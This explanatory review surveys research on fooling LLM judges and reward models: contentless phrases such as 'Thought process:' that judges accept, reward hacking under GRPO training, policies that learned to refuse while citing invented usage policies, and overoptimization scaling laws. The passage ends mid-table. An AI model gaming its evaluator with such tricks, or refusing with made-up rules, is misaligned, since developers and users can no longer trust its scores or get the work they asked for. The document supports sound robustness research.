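# Whether larger and reasoning LLM judges are harder to fool

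## What LLM judges do and what it means to fool one

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades the outputs of another language model, called the policy (a term from reinforcement learning). Developers started using judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because rule-based programs are unreliable when correct answers can look different or a task has no single answer.

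LLM judges are used in both benchmarks and training. In a benchmark, the judge's scores rank finished models, and a bad verdict misstates how good one of them is. In training, the score is the reward, and the training procedure changes the policy to earn higher scores. A bad verdict does more damage in training because it changes the policy itself. For both uses, it matters whether a judge becomes harder to fool when it is larger, reasons before scoring, or has a list of criteria or a correct answer to go by.

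*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the instructions for Omni-Judge, a judge for mathematics, which include one graded answer. The problem is to count the four-digit numbers that begin with 1 and have exactly two identical digits, such as 1447, 1005 and 1231. The solution counts only the numbers in which the repeated digit is 1. There are three places for the second 1, nine choices for the next digit and eight for the last, which makes 216. The correct answer is 432, because another 216 numbers repeat some other digit. The sample judgment lists 216 as the solution's answer, compares it with 432, gives the verdict FALSE and names the missed case. In training, the policy would receive a reward of 0 for a rejection like this one and 1 for an acceptance.

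Fooling a judge means getting a score from it that the quality of the output does not warrant. For example, suppose the policy writes only "Thought process:". The judge should reject this response because it gives no answer. Zhao and colleagues tried ten such responses without content, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution". On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, Omni-Judge accepted "Thought process:" as correct 38.6% of the time.

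### Kinds of judge

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function, R = P(X, C), where X is the set of outputs to assess, C is the context (instructions, criteria and perhaps some graded examples) and R is the verdict. In pointwise scoring, X holds one output, and the judge gives it a score or a yes or no. In pairwise comparison, X holds two outputs, and the judge picks the better one. A pairwise verdict is relative, so one answer wins even if both are worthless. Pairwise comparison also introduces the risk of position bias, in which the order of the two outputs affects the verdict.

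Judges also differ in what their context includes. A reference-free judge sees the task and the output but no correct answer, so it has to work out whether the output is right. A reference-based judge also sees a correct answer and checks the output against it. Omni-Judge had a correct answer to check against when it accepted "Thought process:", even though this task seems easier than judging without one. The context may also include a rubric, a written list of criteria that is either general or specific to one task.

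Judges also differ in what they write before the verdict. A direct-scoring judge gives its verdict immediately. Zhao and colleagues' standard prompt sets up this kind of judge and requires a YES or NO with no explanation. Their alternative prompt turns the same model into a reasoning judge by instructing it to compare the answers step by step before writing YES or NO on a new line. Some reasoning judges don't need such a prompt because their developers trained them to write long chains of thought.

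A scalar reward model is closely related to an LLM judge, but it outputs a single number and writes no text. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers usually build one by replacing the part of a language model that predicts the next word with a part that outputs the number. Papers often call both kinds "reward models", and call an LLM judge a "generative" reward model.

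### Error rates and gold standards

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong or worthless outputs that the judge accepts. It depends on which of these outputs the judge is tested on. A judge can have a low rate on a student model's failed attempts to answer and a very high one on outputs that consist of a single colon.

For judges that give graded scores, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Because the AUC averages over all these pairs, it is a poor guide to the worst case. If a judge scores 99% of wrong answers below every right answer and the other 1% above every right answer, its AUC is 0.99. Yet a policy that produced only wrong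 answers from that 1% would always score higher than any right answer.

Both measures need a gold standard, the check that an experiment treats as the truth. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used a program that compares the policy's final answer with an answer key. The program agreed with a blind manual check on 195 of 200 responses. In the other five, the policy's answer was correct but not in the required box. Five members of Zhao and colleagues' team graded 500 answers, and the majority grade served as the gold standard. Where no answer key exists and human graders cost too much, experiments often use a stronger judge. For example, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trains policies against judges as small as the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, then grades the results with the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

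A stronger judge may share the weaknesses of the judge under test. If it does, reward hacking (a rise in the judge's score without a matching rise in quality) will look like progress. OpenAI's GPT-4o has often served as a gold standard, and in tests by Zhao and colleagues it agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.90 out of 1. But it also accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer to 53.6% of the grade-school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. The danger extends to training, since policies in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training (2026)* won high scores from the gold-standard judge with adversarial outputs.

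### Best-of-n selection

The simplest way to optimize against a judge requires no training. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n candidate answers to one problem, the judge scores them all, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. With a yes-or-no judge, the system may instead resample until the judge accepts an answer.

Suppose a judge has a 5% chance of accepting each wrong answer, independently of the others. If it sees 16 candidates, all wrong, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%. Halving this false-positive rate to 2.5% lowers the chance to about 33%, but doubling the number of candidates to 32 raises it back to about 56%. When the false-positive rate is small, the result depends almost entirely on that rate multiplied by the number of candidates.

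Usually the judge chooses from a mix of right and wrong candidates. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) analyzes a system that resamples until a checker accepts an answer. The system's accuracy can never exceed the share of accepted answers that are right. If a policy solves a problem 20% of the time, and the judge accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, that share is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.04), or 83%. For a policy that succeeds 2% of the time, it is only 29%. More samples do not raise either figure. The paper's experiments used unit tests for code, not LLM judges, but the arithmetic holds for any checker that accepts or rejects answers. Weaker models produced false passes at higher rates, and when false passes were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10. The researchers could detect the false passes only because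 they ran the accepted programs through a second, much longer set of tests.

The independence assumption is the weak part of the worked example because real errors cluster, some of them by problem. Stroebl and colleagues found that a subset of tasks with poor tests largely drove the effect, and that harder problems were more prone to it. If the 5% average came from a judge that accepts half of all wrong answers on one problem in ten and none on the others, at least one of sixteen wrong candidates would get through on about 10% of problems, rather than 56%. On those problems, however, at least one would almost certainly get through, and halving the acceptance rate would barely help.

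Errors also cluster on particular kinds of wrong answer. General-Verifier, another judge that Zhao and colleagues tested, accepted "Thought process:" on 55.2% of the MATH problems and "Solution" on 0.6%. An average over many wrong answers hides this difference. If a policy mostly writes "Thought process:", the judge's error rate on these problems will be close to 55.2%, whatever the average is.

### Group-based reinforcement learning

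Training can shift a policy towards such a phrase. A common method is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which works in a loop:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same problem, for instance eight.
2. The judge scores each of them.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
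4. The algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less so.

Training depends only on how the judge scores each answer relative to the others in its group, not on whether the answer is true. If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

After the division by the standard deviation, an accepted answer gets a larger advantage when the judge accepts fewer answers in the group. For yes-or-no verdicts in a group of eight, Lyu and colleagues give this advantage as √(7(1−q)/(8q)), where q is the share of answers that the judge accepts. An accepted answer gets about 0.35 when the judge accepts seven of the eight, and about 2.5 when it accepts only one. On a hard problem, where honest attempts mostly fail, a trick that the judge accepts is often the only answer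 with a reward, so the algorithm reinforces it strongly.

Lyu and colleagues observed this when they trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters in 36 GRPO runs against seven judges. For all but three control runs, they had planted 14 worthless answer patterns at low rates in the policy's earlier fine-tuning. The policy came to exploit at least one pattern in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems with planted patterns, but in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. When the judge accepted a worthless pattern, the policy received about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard problems as on the easy ones.

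A single accepted wrong answer is enough to spoil a best-of-n selection, but training must reward a pattern many times before the pattern takes over. The worked example leaves out this difference. In the 12 runs with exploitation, the first pattern to take hold had already been rewarded in 234 to 804 responses. Another run paired a judge known to be vulnerable with a policy that had no planted patterns. Only 5 of its 76,800 responses fell into any of the 14 families, and no pattern took hold.

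### Honest error, fixed attacks and training against a judge

A judge can be reliable in at least three senses. It may make few honest errors, which are wrong verdicts on ordinary answers from a policy that has not adapted to it. It may withstand fixed attacks, which are predetermined manipulations that a researcher tries on it without training anything. Or it may stay accurate when a policy trains against it, using its score as the reward.

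A judge that grades ordinary answers accurately can still be fooled. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, gave the right verdict on 94.3% of the answers in VerifyBench, a benchmark for reference-based judges. But in tests by Zhao and colleagues, it accepted contentless answers 66.8% of the time, averaged over ten such answers and five sets of problems. It can do well on the benchmark and still fail these tests because collections of models' ordinary answers include hardly any contentless ones, such as a lone colon.

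The researchers had found the flaw by accident while training a 7-billion-parameter policy against this judge with REINFORCE, an older algorithm than GRPO. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). On 5,000 fresh problems, 94% of the trained policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:", a phrase nobody had planted. The judge put the accuracy of these outputs at about 90%.

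A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers can even be easier to fool. Lyu and colleagues compared a small judge with a version of it fine-tuned for verification. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (0.979 against 0.933), but it accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. Across the 24 runs with their four main judges, the researchers also tested how well various quantities measured before training separated the patterns that policies later exploited from the rest. Accuracy had an AUC of 0.379, worse than chance. Four judges are too few to conclude that more accurate judges are easier to exploit, but the result is reason enough not to use accuracy as a stand-in for robustness.

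Fixed attacks were far more informative. The judge's false-positive rate on each pattern reached an AUC of 0.937, but the pattern with the highest rate was the first exploited in only 6 of the 12 runs with exploitation. The rate doesn't account for how often the policy writes the pattern in the first place. Multiplying the two raised the AUC to 0.974, and the pattern with the highest product was the first exploited in all 12 runs. A judge may therefore fail a fixed attack badly but not be exploited during training, because the policy almost never tries that attack.

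A judge can also resist every attack on a list and still be fooled during training, because the list includes only attacks that someone thought to try. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern by rule, as a developer might after an audit, and each time the policy learned to exploit a different one. The first exploit also doesn't always last. In four of six other runs, each with only two planted patterns, the policy first adopted the pattern that the judge accepted less often. In three of those four, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300.

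## Three views on whether better judges are harder to fool

Researchers disagree about whether these failures will fade as judges improve. On the capability view, a better judge is harder to fool because it makes fewer mistakes that can be exploited. On the optimization view, even a very good judge makes some mistakes, and a policy trained against it will find them. On the evidence view, a judge's ability matters less than what it can check an answer against and whether its task requires it to check. Few papers defend one of these views in full; more often, a paper's results support a view but the paper makes a narrower claim.

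### The capability view

The argument starts from the claim that checking work is easier than doing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lays out a research plan in which a reward model learns from a user's feedback what the user wants, then supplies the reward for training another model. One of the plan's two assumptions is that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". "Easier" could mean requiring less labor or fewer insights, or it could have its formal meaning from computational complexity theory. The paper's formal example is a round trip through a graph that visits every vertex exactly once. Finding such a route can take exponential time with known algorithms, but checking a proposed route is quick. A less formal example is a research paper, which takes expertise and hard work to write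 but which peer reviewers routinely assess.

The assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, because checking an output that is only "yes" means answering the question. Leike and colleagues argued that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said he would defend the claim for academic research, including AI alignment research.

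In the 2018 plan, a person evaluates the work, with help on hard tasks from models trained on narrower tasks. For a novel, these models might summarize the plot and check the grammar, which are both simpler than writing the book. Another talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the same reason for having AI systems help human evaluators. An LLM judge gives the verdict itself instead of assisting a person. Zhao and colleagues say the principle that evaluation is easier than generation has fueled the rise of such judges.

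The next premise is that judging draws on the same skills as other reasoning tasks. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *RM-R1* that a grader has to infer which criteria matter, weigh them against each other and think through an answer's consequences. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *J1* that both people and machines judge better when they learn to reason. If so, a judge should benefit from whatever improves reasoning on other tasks, such as more parameters or more time to think.

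Both groups built judges on this premise. They used pairs of responses with a known winner, so a verdict can be marked right or wrong, like the answer to a mathematics problem. The judge writes out its reasoning and a verdict, and reinforcement learning rewards verdicts that pick the winner. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge trained in a similar way. DeepSeek-GRM writes its own grading principles for each query, and it can score the same responses many times and add up the scores.

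All three groups report gains on judge benchmarks. A 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge scored higher on average than reward models with 70 billion and 340 billion parameters. The larger J1 judge beat the model it was trained from on all five benchmarks. A 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM with 32 votes roughly matched a 671-billion-parameter version with one vote.

The argument from accuracy to robustness also assumes that being fooled is an ordinary judging error, which becomes rarer as other errors do. The builders mostly leave this assumption unstated. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) comes closer to stating it, saying that reasoning before scoring improves supervision and that bare numerical scores for single steps are susceptible to reward hacking. Leike and colleagues wrote that a better reward model would in principle solve the problem of policies gaming it, but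 that whether this works in practice was one of the biggest open questions and possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

This last premise has the least support. Judge benchmarks mostly measure mistakes on responses that weren't designed to fool the judge, and the training data has the same limit. For everyday requests, Whitehouse and colleagues produced the worse response by having a model answer a distorted version of the request. For mathematics, they sampled solutions with wrong final answers. Neither procedure selects for responses that win a judge's approval without deserving it. Liu, Wang and colleagues left using DeepSeek-GRM as a reward in reinforcement learning for future work.

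### The optimization view

This view assumes that every judge makes some errors. Training then works as a search for those errors, and the policy can find them without any intention to deceive.

Leike and colleagues reproduce an early case from Atari games, in which researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its actual game score plummeted. Leike and colleagues note that an agent may not be able to give a reward model any input it likes, because it has to produce that input by acting in its environment. An LLM judge has little of this protection, since the policy writes the text that the judge reads.

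A better judge also changes which errors remain. If a developer switches to a judge that rejects every contentless answer, such as a lone colon, undeserved rewards will go only to outputs whose faults the new judge misses. Those faults are likely to be harder for other judges to notice too, and perhaps for people, so the next exploit may be much more difficult to detect.

The view's other premise is that a judge that reads more closely can also be swayed by bad reasons, because it weighs the reasons given in an output. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, models trained against reasoning judges learned to refuse a request, cite an invented usage policy that forbade it, and declare the refusal appropriate. Unlike fooling a judge with a colon, this trick works only if the judge gives weight to stated reasons.

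The two papers whose results best support this view do not assert it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* concludes that reasoning judges are more effective in training than direct-scoring ones, as measured by the gold standard, and calls for work on making judges more robust. Zhao and colleagues found that larger judges are often more vulnerable to answers with no content, but they consider the flaw fixable. They nearly eliminated it in their own judges by fine-tuning them on examples of empty opening sentences.

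The argument's main gap is that it includes no estimate of how long the search takes. If a policy would produce a particular exploit once in a billion responses, that exploit will almost certainly never be rewarded in a training run of 100,000 responses. Lyu and colleagues' run without planted patterns, in which no exploit took hold, is a small example. The capability view could therefore be right in practice even if every judge has flaws. Developers can also keep correcting the reward model during training, as Leike and colleagues recommend, so that the policy has to fool a judge that keeps changing. This helps only if someone notices the exploit, which becomes harder as exploits become more convincing.

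### The evidence view

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, explicitly takes this view of reference-free judges, arguing that they can assess only whether an answer looks correct and so score plausibility, not correctness. Among ordinary answers, the plausible ones are often correct, which would explain how a judge can do well on benchmarks. But training a model on the judge's scores rewards plausible answers whether or not they are correct, so plausibility becomes a less reliable sign of correctness.

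Zhou's claim can be true even if evaluating is easier than generating. Checking an answer may be easier than finding it but harder than recognizing that it looks right, and a judge asked for a verdict can give one without checking. By contrast, a program that checks a route through a graph has to follow it edge by edge, so how plausible the route looks doesn't affect the result. Zhou's judges also grade short final answers, which are close to the yes-or-no answers that Leike and colleagues treated as an exception.

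Zhou models each judge as more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, and shows that no panel of judges avoids this problem if its members respond to the same signal. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge alone accepts 50% of wrong answers. If their errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time. Because the same answers tend to fool all of them, the rate is 36.5%. If training makes every wrong answer convincing, it rises to 72.9%.

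Zhou argues that larger judges share the weakness, but assumes this in the model rather than proving it. A more capable judge might notice that a step fails and no longer find the answer plausible. The capability view depends on whether this happens often enough, which is an empirical question.

Zhou's remedy is to have the judge commit to its own answer before it uses the candidate, then accept only an exact match. If the judge's answer is independent of the candidate, the judge can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate is therefore at most its error rate on the problems the policy got wrong. A judge that solves 90% of those problems accepts at most 10% of the wrong answers, however convincing they are. In Zhou's experiments, committing first removed nearly all the false positives of a judge that had already been told to recompute the answer.

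This limit depends on the judge's ability. If the judge solves only 30% of the problems, the limit is 70%, which offers little protection. Zhou also found that committing first made the smallest judge worse. The limit is looser if the judge and policy tend to fail on the same problems, as models with similar training might. The method also needs a final answer that a program can match exactly, which an essay doesn't have.

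A judge may also have the correct answer and not use it, as when Omni-Judge accepted "Thought process:". Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question from the prompt made such judges much less vulnerable. This fits a broader version of the evidence view, in which the comparison a judge makes matters more than the information it has.

Part of the apparent benefit of reasoning may come from doing the task in a different order. Some support for this comes from judge developers who favor the capability view. RM-R1 prompts the judge to solve mathematics and coding problems itself before it compares the responses, and Whitehouse and colleagues report that J1 judges learned to write their own reference answers.

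### Questions that divide the views

If the capability view is right, a larger judge should do better against both fixed attacks and training pressure. If the optimization view is right, it may do better only against fixed attacks. Tests with fixed attacks alone can't distinguish the two views, so distinguishing them requires testing judges of several sizes, each against both fixed attacks and a policy in training.

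The views also differ on whether reasoning corrects a judge's mistakes or defends a verdict already settled by the answer's appearance. Either could result from the way reasoning judges are trained. To produce examples for RM-R1, Chen and colleagues asked a stronger model to justify why the known winner was better. The later reinforcement learning rewarded only the final verdict, whether or not the stated reasons were true. One of their showcase judgments compares two lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease and correctly prefers the second. One reason it gives is that the first list includes vision loss, which it says is not typical of the disease, although sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and impair sight. Liu, Wang and colleagues also found that when they gave their model the right verdict in advance, it sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

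A third dispute is about how to tell whether a judge has been fooled. Using a stronger judge as the gold standard is reasonable if stronger judges are harder to fool, but that is the claim in dispute. On the optimization view, an exploit that fools a good judge may well fool a better one. On the evidence view, the gold standard needs information that the judge being tested lacks. Zhou checks final answers against an answer key that is never used in a prompt or a reward. This is sound for arithmetic but has no obvious equivalent for creative writing.

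Finally, it is unclear whether a judge's own skill matters or the gap between its skill and the policy's, called the capability gap. Even if the judge stays fixed, its error depends on how accurate the policy is. Zhou shows that a judge overstates the policy's accuracy by (1 − a)f − am, where a is that accuracy, f is the judge's false-positive rate, and m is the share of right answers it rejects. With f at 0.9 and m at 0.05, the overstatement is 71 percentage points for a policy that is right 20% of the time and 4.5 points for one that is right 90% of the time. A stronger policy thus gives a bad judge fewer wrong answers to accept, at least until developers move the policy to harder tasks. But a stronger policy's wrong answers may also be more convincing, which would raise f. If that effect is large, a judge that is good enough for today's policy will need to improve as the policy does.

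## Whether larger judges are fooled less

Within a model family, larger judges have generally been fooled less by policies trained against them, though they were still fooled often. But in tests with answers that had no content, the largest open judges did much worse than mid-sized ones. The evidence from training is older and begins with scalar reward models.

### Scaling laws for scalar reward models

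In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared reward models of many sizes. Getting enough verdicts from human graders would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It picked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and they used 90,000 of these verdicts to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

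As optimization continued, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. The researchers measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for the original policy and grows as the probabilities of its outputs shift. For best-of-n selection, it depends only on the number of candidates and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm. It grows slowly, from about 1.8 for 16 candidates to 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

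- Best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the original policy. α reflects the benefit of optimizing, and β reflects the loss that builds up as optimization continues. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 candidates and tested it with up to 60,000, so its fit above 1,000 candidates was a real prediction.

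As the proxy grew, β fell smoothly under both methods. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, so size affected the curve only through β. That curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, at a height of βd. If α is 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79, so a modest fall in β allows considerably more optimization before the decline begins. A larger proxy raised the peak and postponed the decline but did not remove it, because both formulas eventually turn downward for any positive β.

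Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimization then makes answers longer than is useful. If so, larger proxies judge unfamiliar outputs better, as the capability view predicts. They also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on ordinary held-out comparisons were equally robust, whether their accuracy came from size or more data. That would mean size helps only by improving accuracy.

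The policy's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy score and gold score was also nearly the same for both.

The setup probably makes large proxies look harder to fool than they are. The gold model and the proxies share an architecture, and every proxy was trained on the gold model's verdicts, so a weakness they all share would not appear as a gap between their scores. Gao and colleagues also warn that their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that their formulas may not hold for policies that can.

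They found no equally simple formula for the effect of training data size. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one, in which the highest gold reward a developer can reach by optimizing against a proxy grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

The argument treats each possible response as having a random, normally distributed quality. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest. If a fraction p of all responses suits a given prompt, the proxy can help choose among roughly 2pM of them. The expected quality of the best of N random draws grows only as √(2 log N) standard deviations. A similar argument limits the gain from optimization, so the total gain is at most σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where K is the KL divergence and σ is the standard deviation of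 quality. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the data can't support any further gain, and more optimization risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Over this 500-fold increase in data, √(log M) rises by only about 40%.

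This revises Gao and colleagues' results on data, but not on size. The formula fitted well at all three proxy sizes, which supports its shape but does not show that a larger proxy reaches a higher peak. The experiments also selected or reweighted sampled responses rather than training a policy. M has no direct counterpart for an LLM judge that a developer only prompts, because such a judge has usually not been fitted to comparisons for the task.

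A closer match is *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2025), in which Raychev, Lile and Rafailov varied the sizes of both the policy and an LLM judge between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. They trained the policy on creative writing with online direct preference optimization, which makes a policy more likely to write the preferred response of each newly sampled pair. According to Wang's summary in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the judge's size mattered most, even when the judge was already far larger than the policy. ICLR 2026 did not accept the *Scaling Laws* paper. Creative writing also has no answer key, so the finding depends on how sound its gold standard is.

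### Training against judges of different sizes

Wang's own study uses the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, which have an answer key, and two Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Wang first trained each policy on 2,000 worked solutions, after which the smaller one solved 33% of held-out problems and the larger one 61%. Wang then trained them against a judge with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, using eight answers to each of eight problems per step.

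The judges were general-purpose models with no further training, and they judged whether a solution's final answer was correct without seeing a reference answer. Wang based the reward on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No" as the judge's next token, rather than on the yes-or-no verdict, so even a small increase in the judge's confidence in "Yes" raised the policy's reward.

To compare judges that differ in how readily they say yes, Wang set a separate acceptance threshold for each pairing of policy and judge. At the start of training, each judge accepted 80% of the policy's right answers. Some judges already accepted many wrong answers at this threshold, so the main measure is the rise in the false-positive rate as a share of the room it had to rise:

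h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR₀ is the false-positive rate before training, and FPR is the rate later. The plateau is the average of h over steps 101 to 150. It is roughly the share of initially rejected wrong answers that the judge comes to accept, though the answers themselves change as the policy writes new ones. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and 47% later. That is a rise of 31 percentage points out of a possible 84, which gives a plateau of about 0.37.

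The results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy were as follows:

| Judge | Parameters | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 0.816 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 0.374 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 0.834 |
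| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 0.673 |
| OLMo-2 | 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 0.989 |
| OLMo-2 | 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 0.853 |

Within every family, the larger judge had the lower plateau. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced the same order among the Qwen judges, with plateaus of 0.965, 0.654 and 0.414 from the smallest judge to the largest. The largest Qwen judge also took much longer to fool. With the smaller policy, h reached 0.5 after about 19 steps under the 1.5-billion-parameter judge and 26 under the 3-billion-parameter one. Under the 7-billion-parameter judge, only one run in four reached 0.5, at step 119.

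The size effect is less certain outside the Qwen family. The difference in plateau between the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen judges was 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.51. It was 0.16 (0.02 to 0.30) between the two Llama judges and 0.14 (0.00 to 0.27) between the two OLMo judges. These judges also come from different releases of their families, so size is not the only difference between them. Wang chose the plateau as a measure after seeing it in the Qwen results, so the Llama and OLMo comparisons, where the effects were smaller, are fairer tests of the measure.

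Results varied as much between model families as between model sizes. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the plateau ranged from 0.37 to 0.85, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge did slightly worse than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Since every policy was a Qwen model, the experiment can't show whether Qwen judges are more robust in general or only against policies from their own family.

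The judge's skill at separating right from wrong answers before training explains part of this. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, a higher AUC, which measures this skill, went with a lower plateau (rank correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14). That fits the capability view, but there are exceptions. On the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's answers, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge had about the same AUC as the smaller Llama judge but plateaued at 0.98, compared with 0.80 for the Llama judge.

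Differences between the judges may explain why the correlation also seems to contradict Lyu and colleagues' finding that accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to exploitation. Their fine-tuned judge was more accurate because it had been trained for verification, whereas Wang used only general-purpose models. General capability may make a judge somewhat more robust as well as more accurate, while fine-tuning on ordinary answers may improve only its accuracy. Neither study tested this directly.

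### How much protection the largest judge gave

Even with a plateau of 0.37, the best judge still accepted about half of all wrong answers. Training against it neither visibly helped nor harmed the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, which solved 61% of held-out problems both before training and at step 150. When Wang rewarded the same policy with the answer key instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points on a larger set of problems. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy showed no clear gain even with the answer key, so its lack of progress is weak evidence about the judge.

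Accuracy fell with weaker judges. Under the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%, while the share of its held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 68% to 100%. Under the 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, accuracy fell to 2%. The larger judge prevented a collapse in these runs, but it did not improve the policy, which is the purpose of training.

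The answers that fooled the judges looked like ordinary solutions. One problem asks how many pictures three children drew. The policy correctly works out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but adds these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the answer. Of 220 accepted answers that an AI agent read and classified, 127 had a wrong plan, such as a missing step, and 54 had an arithmetic slip.

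The optimization view suggests that a larger judge leaves only subtler errors for the policy to find, so simple slips should be rarer under larger judges. But they were about equally common under all three Qwen judges, at 10, 12 and 9 out of 40. Another of Wang's tests gives the idea some support. Wrong answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge hardly fooled the smaller Llama judge, while those that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges partly did. Zhou likewise found that answers from a policy that had learned to fool one judge also fooled a judge with 14 billion parameters. So exploits that work on a better judge may be more general, even if their faults are no harder to describe. Wang's evidence is thin, because some of the answers counted as fooling the largest Qwen judge were correct and the grading program had misread them.

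The same misreadings affect the plateaus slightly. In a manual check of 300 accepted answers that the program had marked wrong, 17 were correct, and 12 of these came from the larger policy under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Correcting for them lowers that judge's plateau from 0.414 to 0.367, which slightly increases the larger judge's advantage.

The study is limited to one task, one prompt and one training recipe, with two to four runs for each combination. The judges had at most 8 billion parameters and gave their verdicts in a single token, without reasoning. Training was short, and "plateau" may be too strong a word, since h was still rising under the smaller Llama judge after step 150. Wang, the only author, designed the stages and reports having checked the numbers, while an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the code, ran the experiments, computed the statistics and drafted the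 paper. The paper records its plans and deviations in unusual detail, but an independent replication would add more than further analysis of the same runs.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, larger direct-scoring judges also delayed reward hacking. Together with the reward model curves, this is fairly consistent evidence that greater size delays exploitation and reduces the damage, though no size tested in these experiments stopped it.

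### Contentless answers

Fixed attacks with contentless answers give a different picture. Zhao and colleagues tried their ten on reference-based judges, which had only to notice that the response contained no answer to compare. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH, the AIME mathematics competition and two collections of general questions. The table sets each judge's average false-positive rate beside its accuracy on the ordinary answers in VerifyBench:

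| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Contentless answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% |
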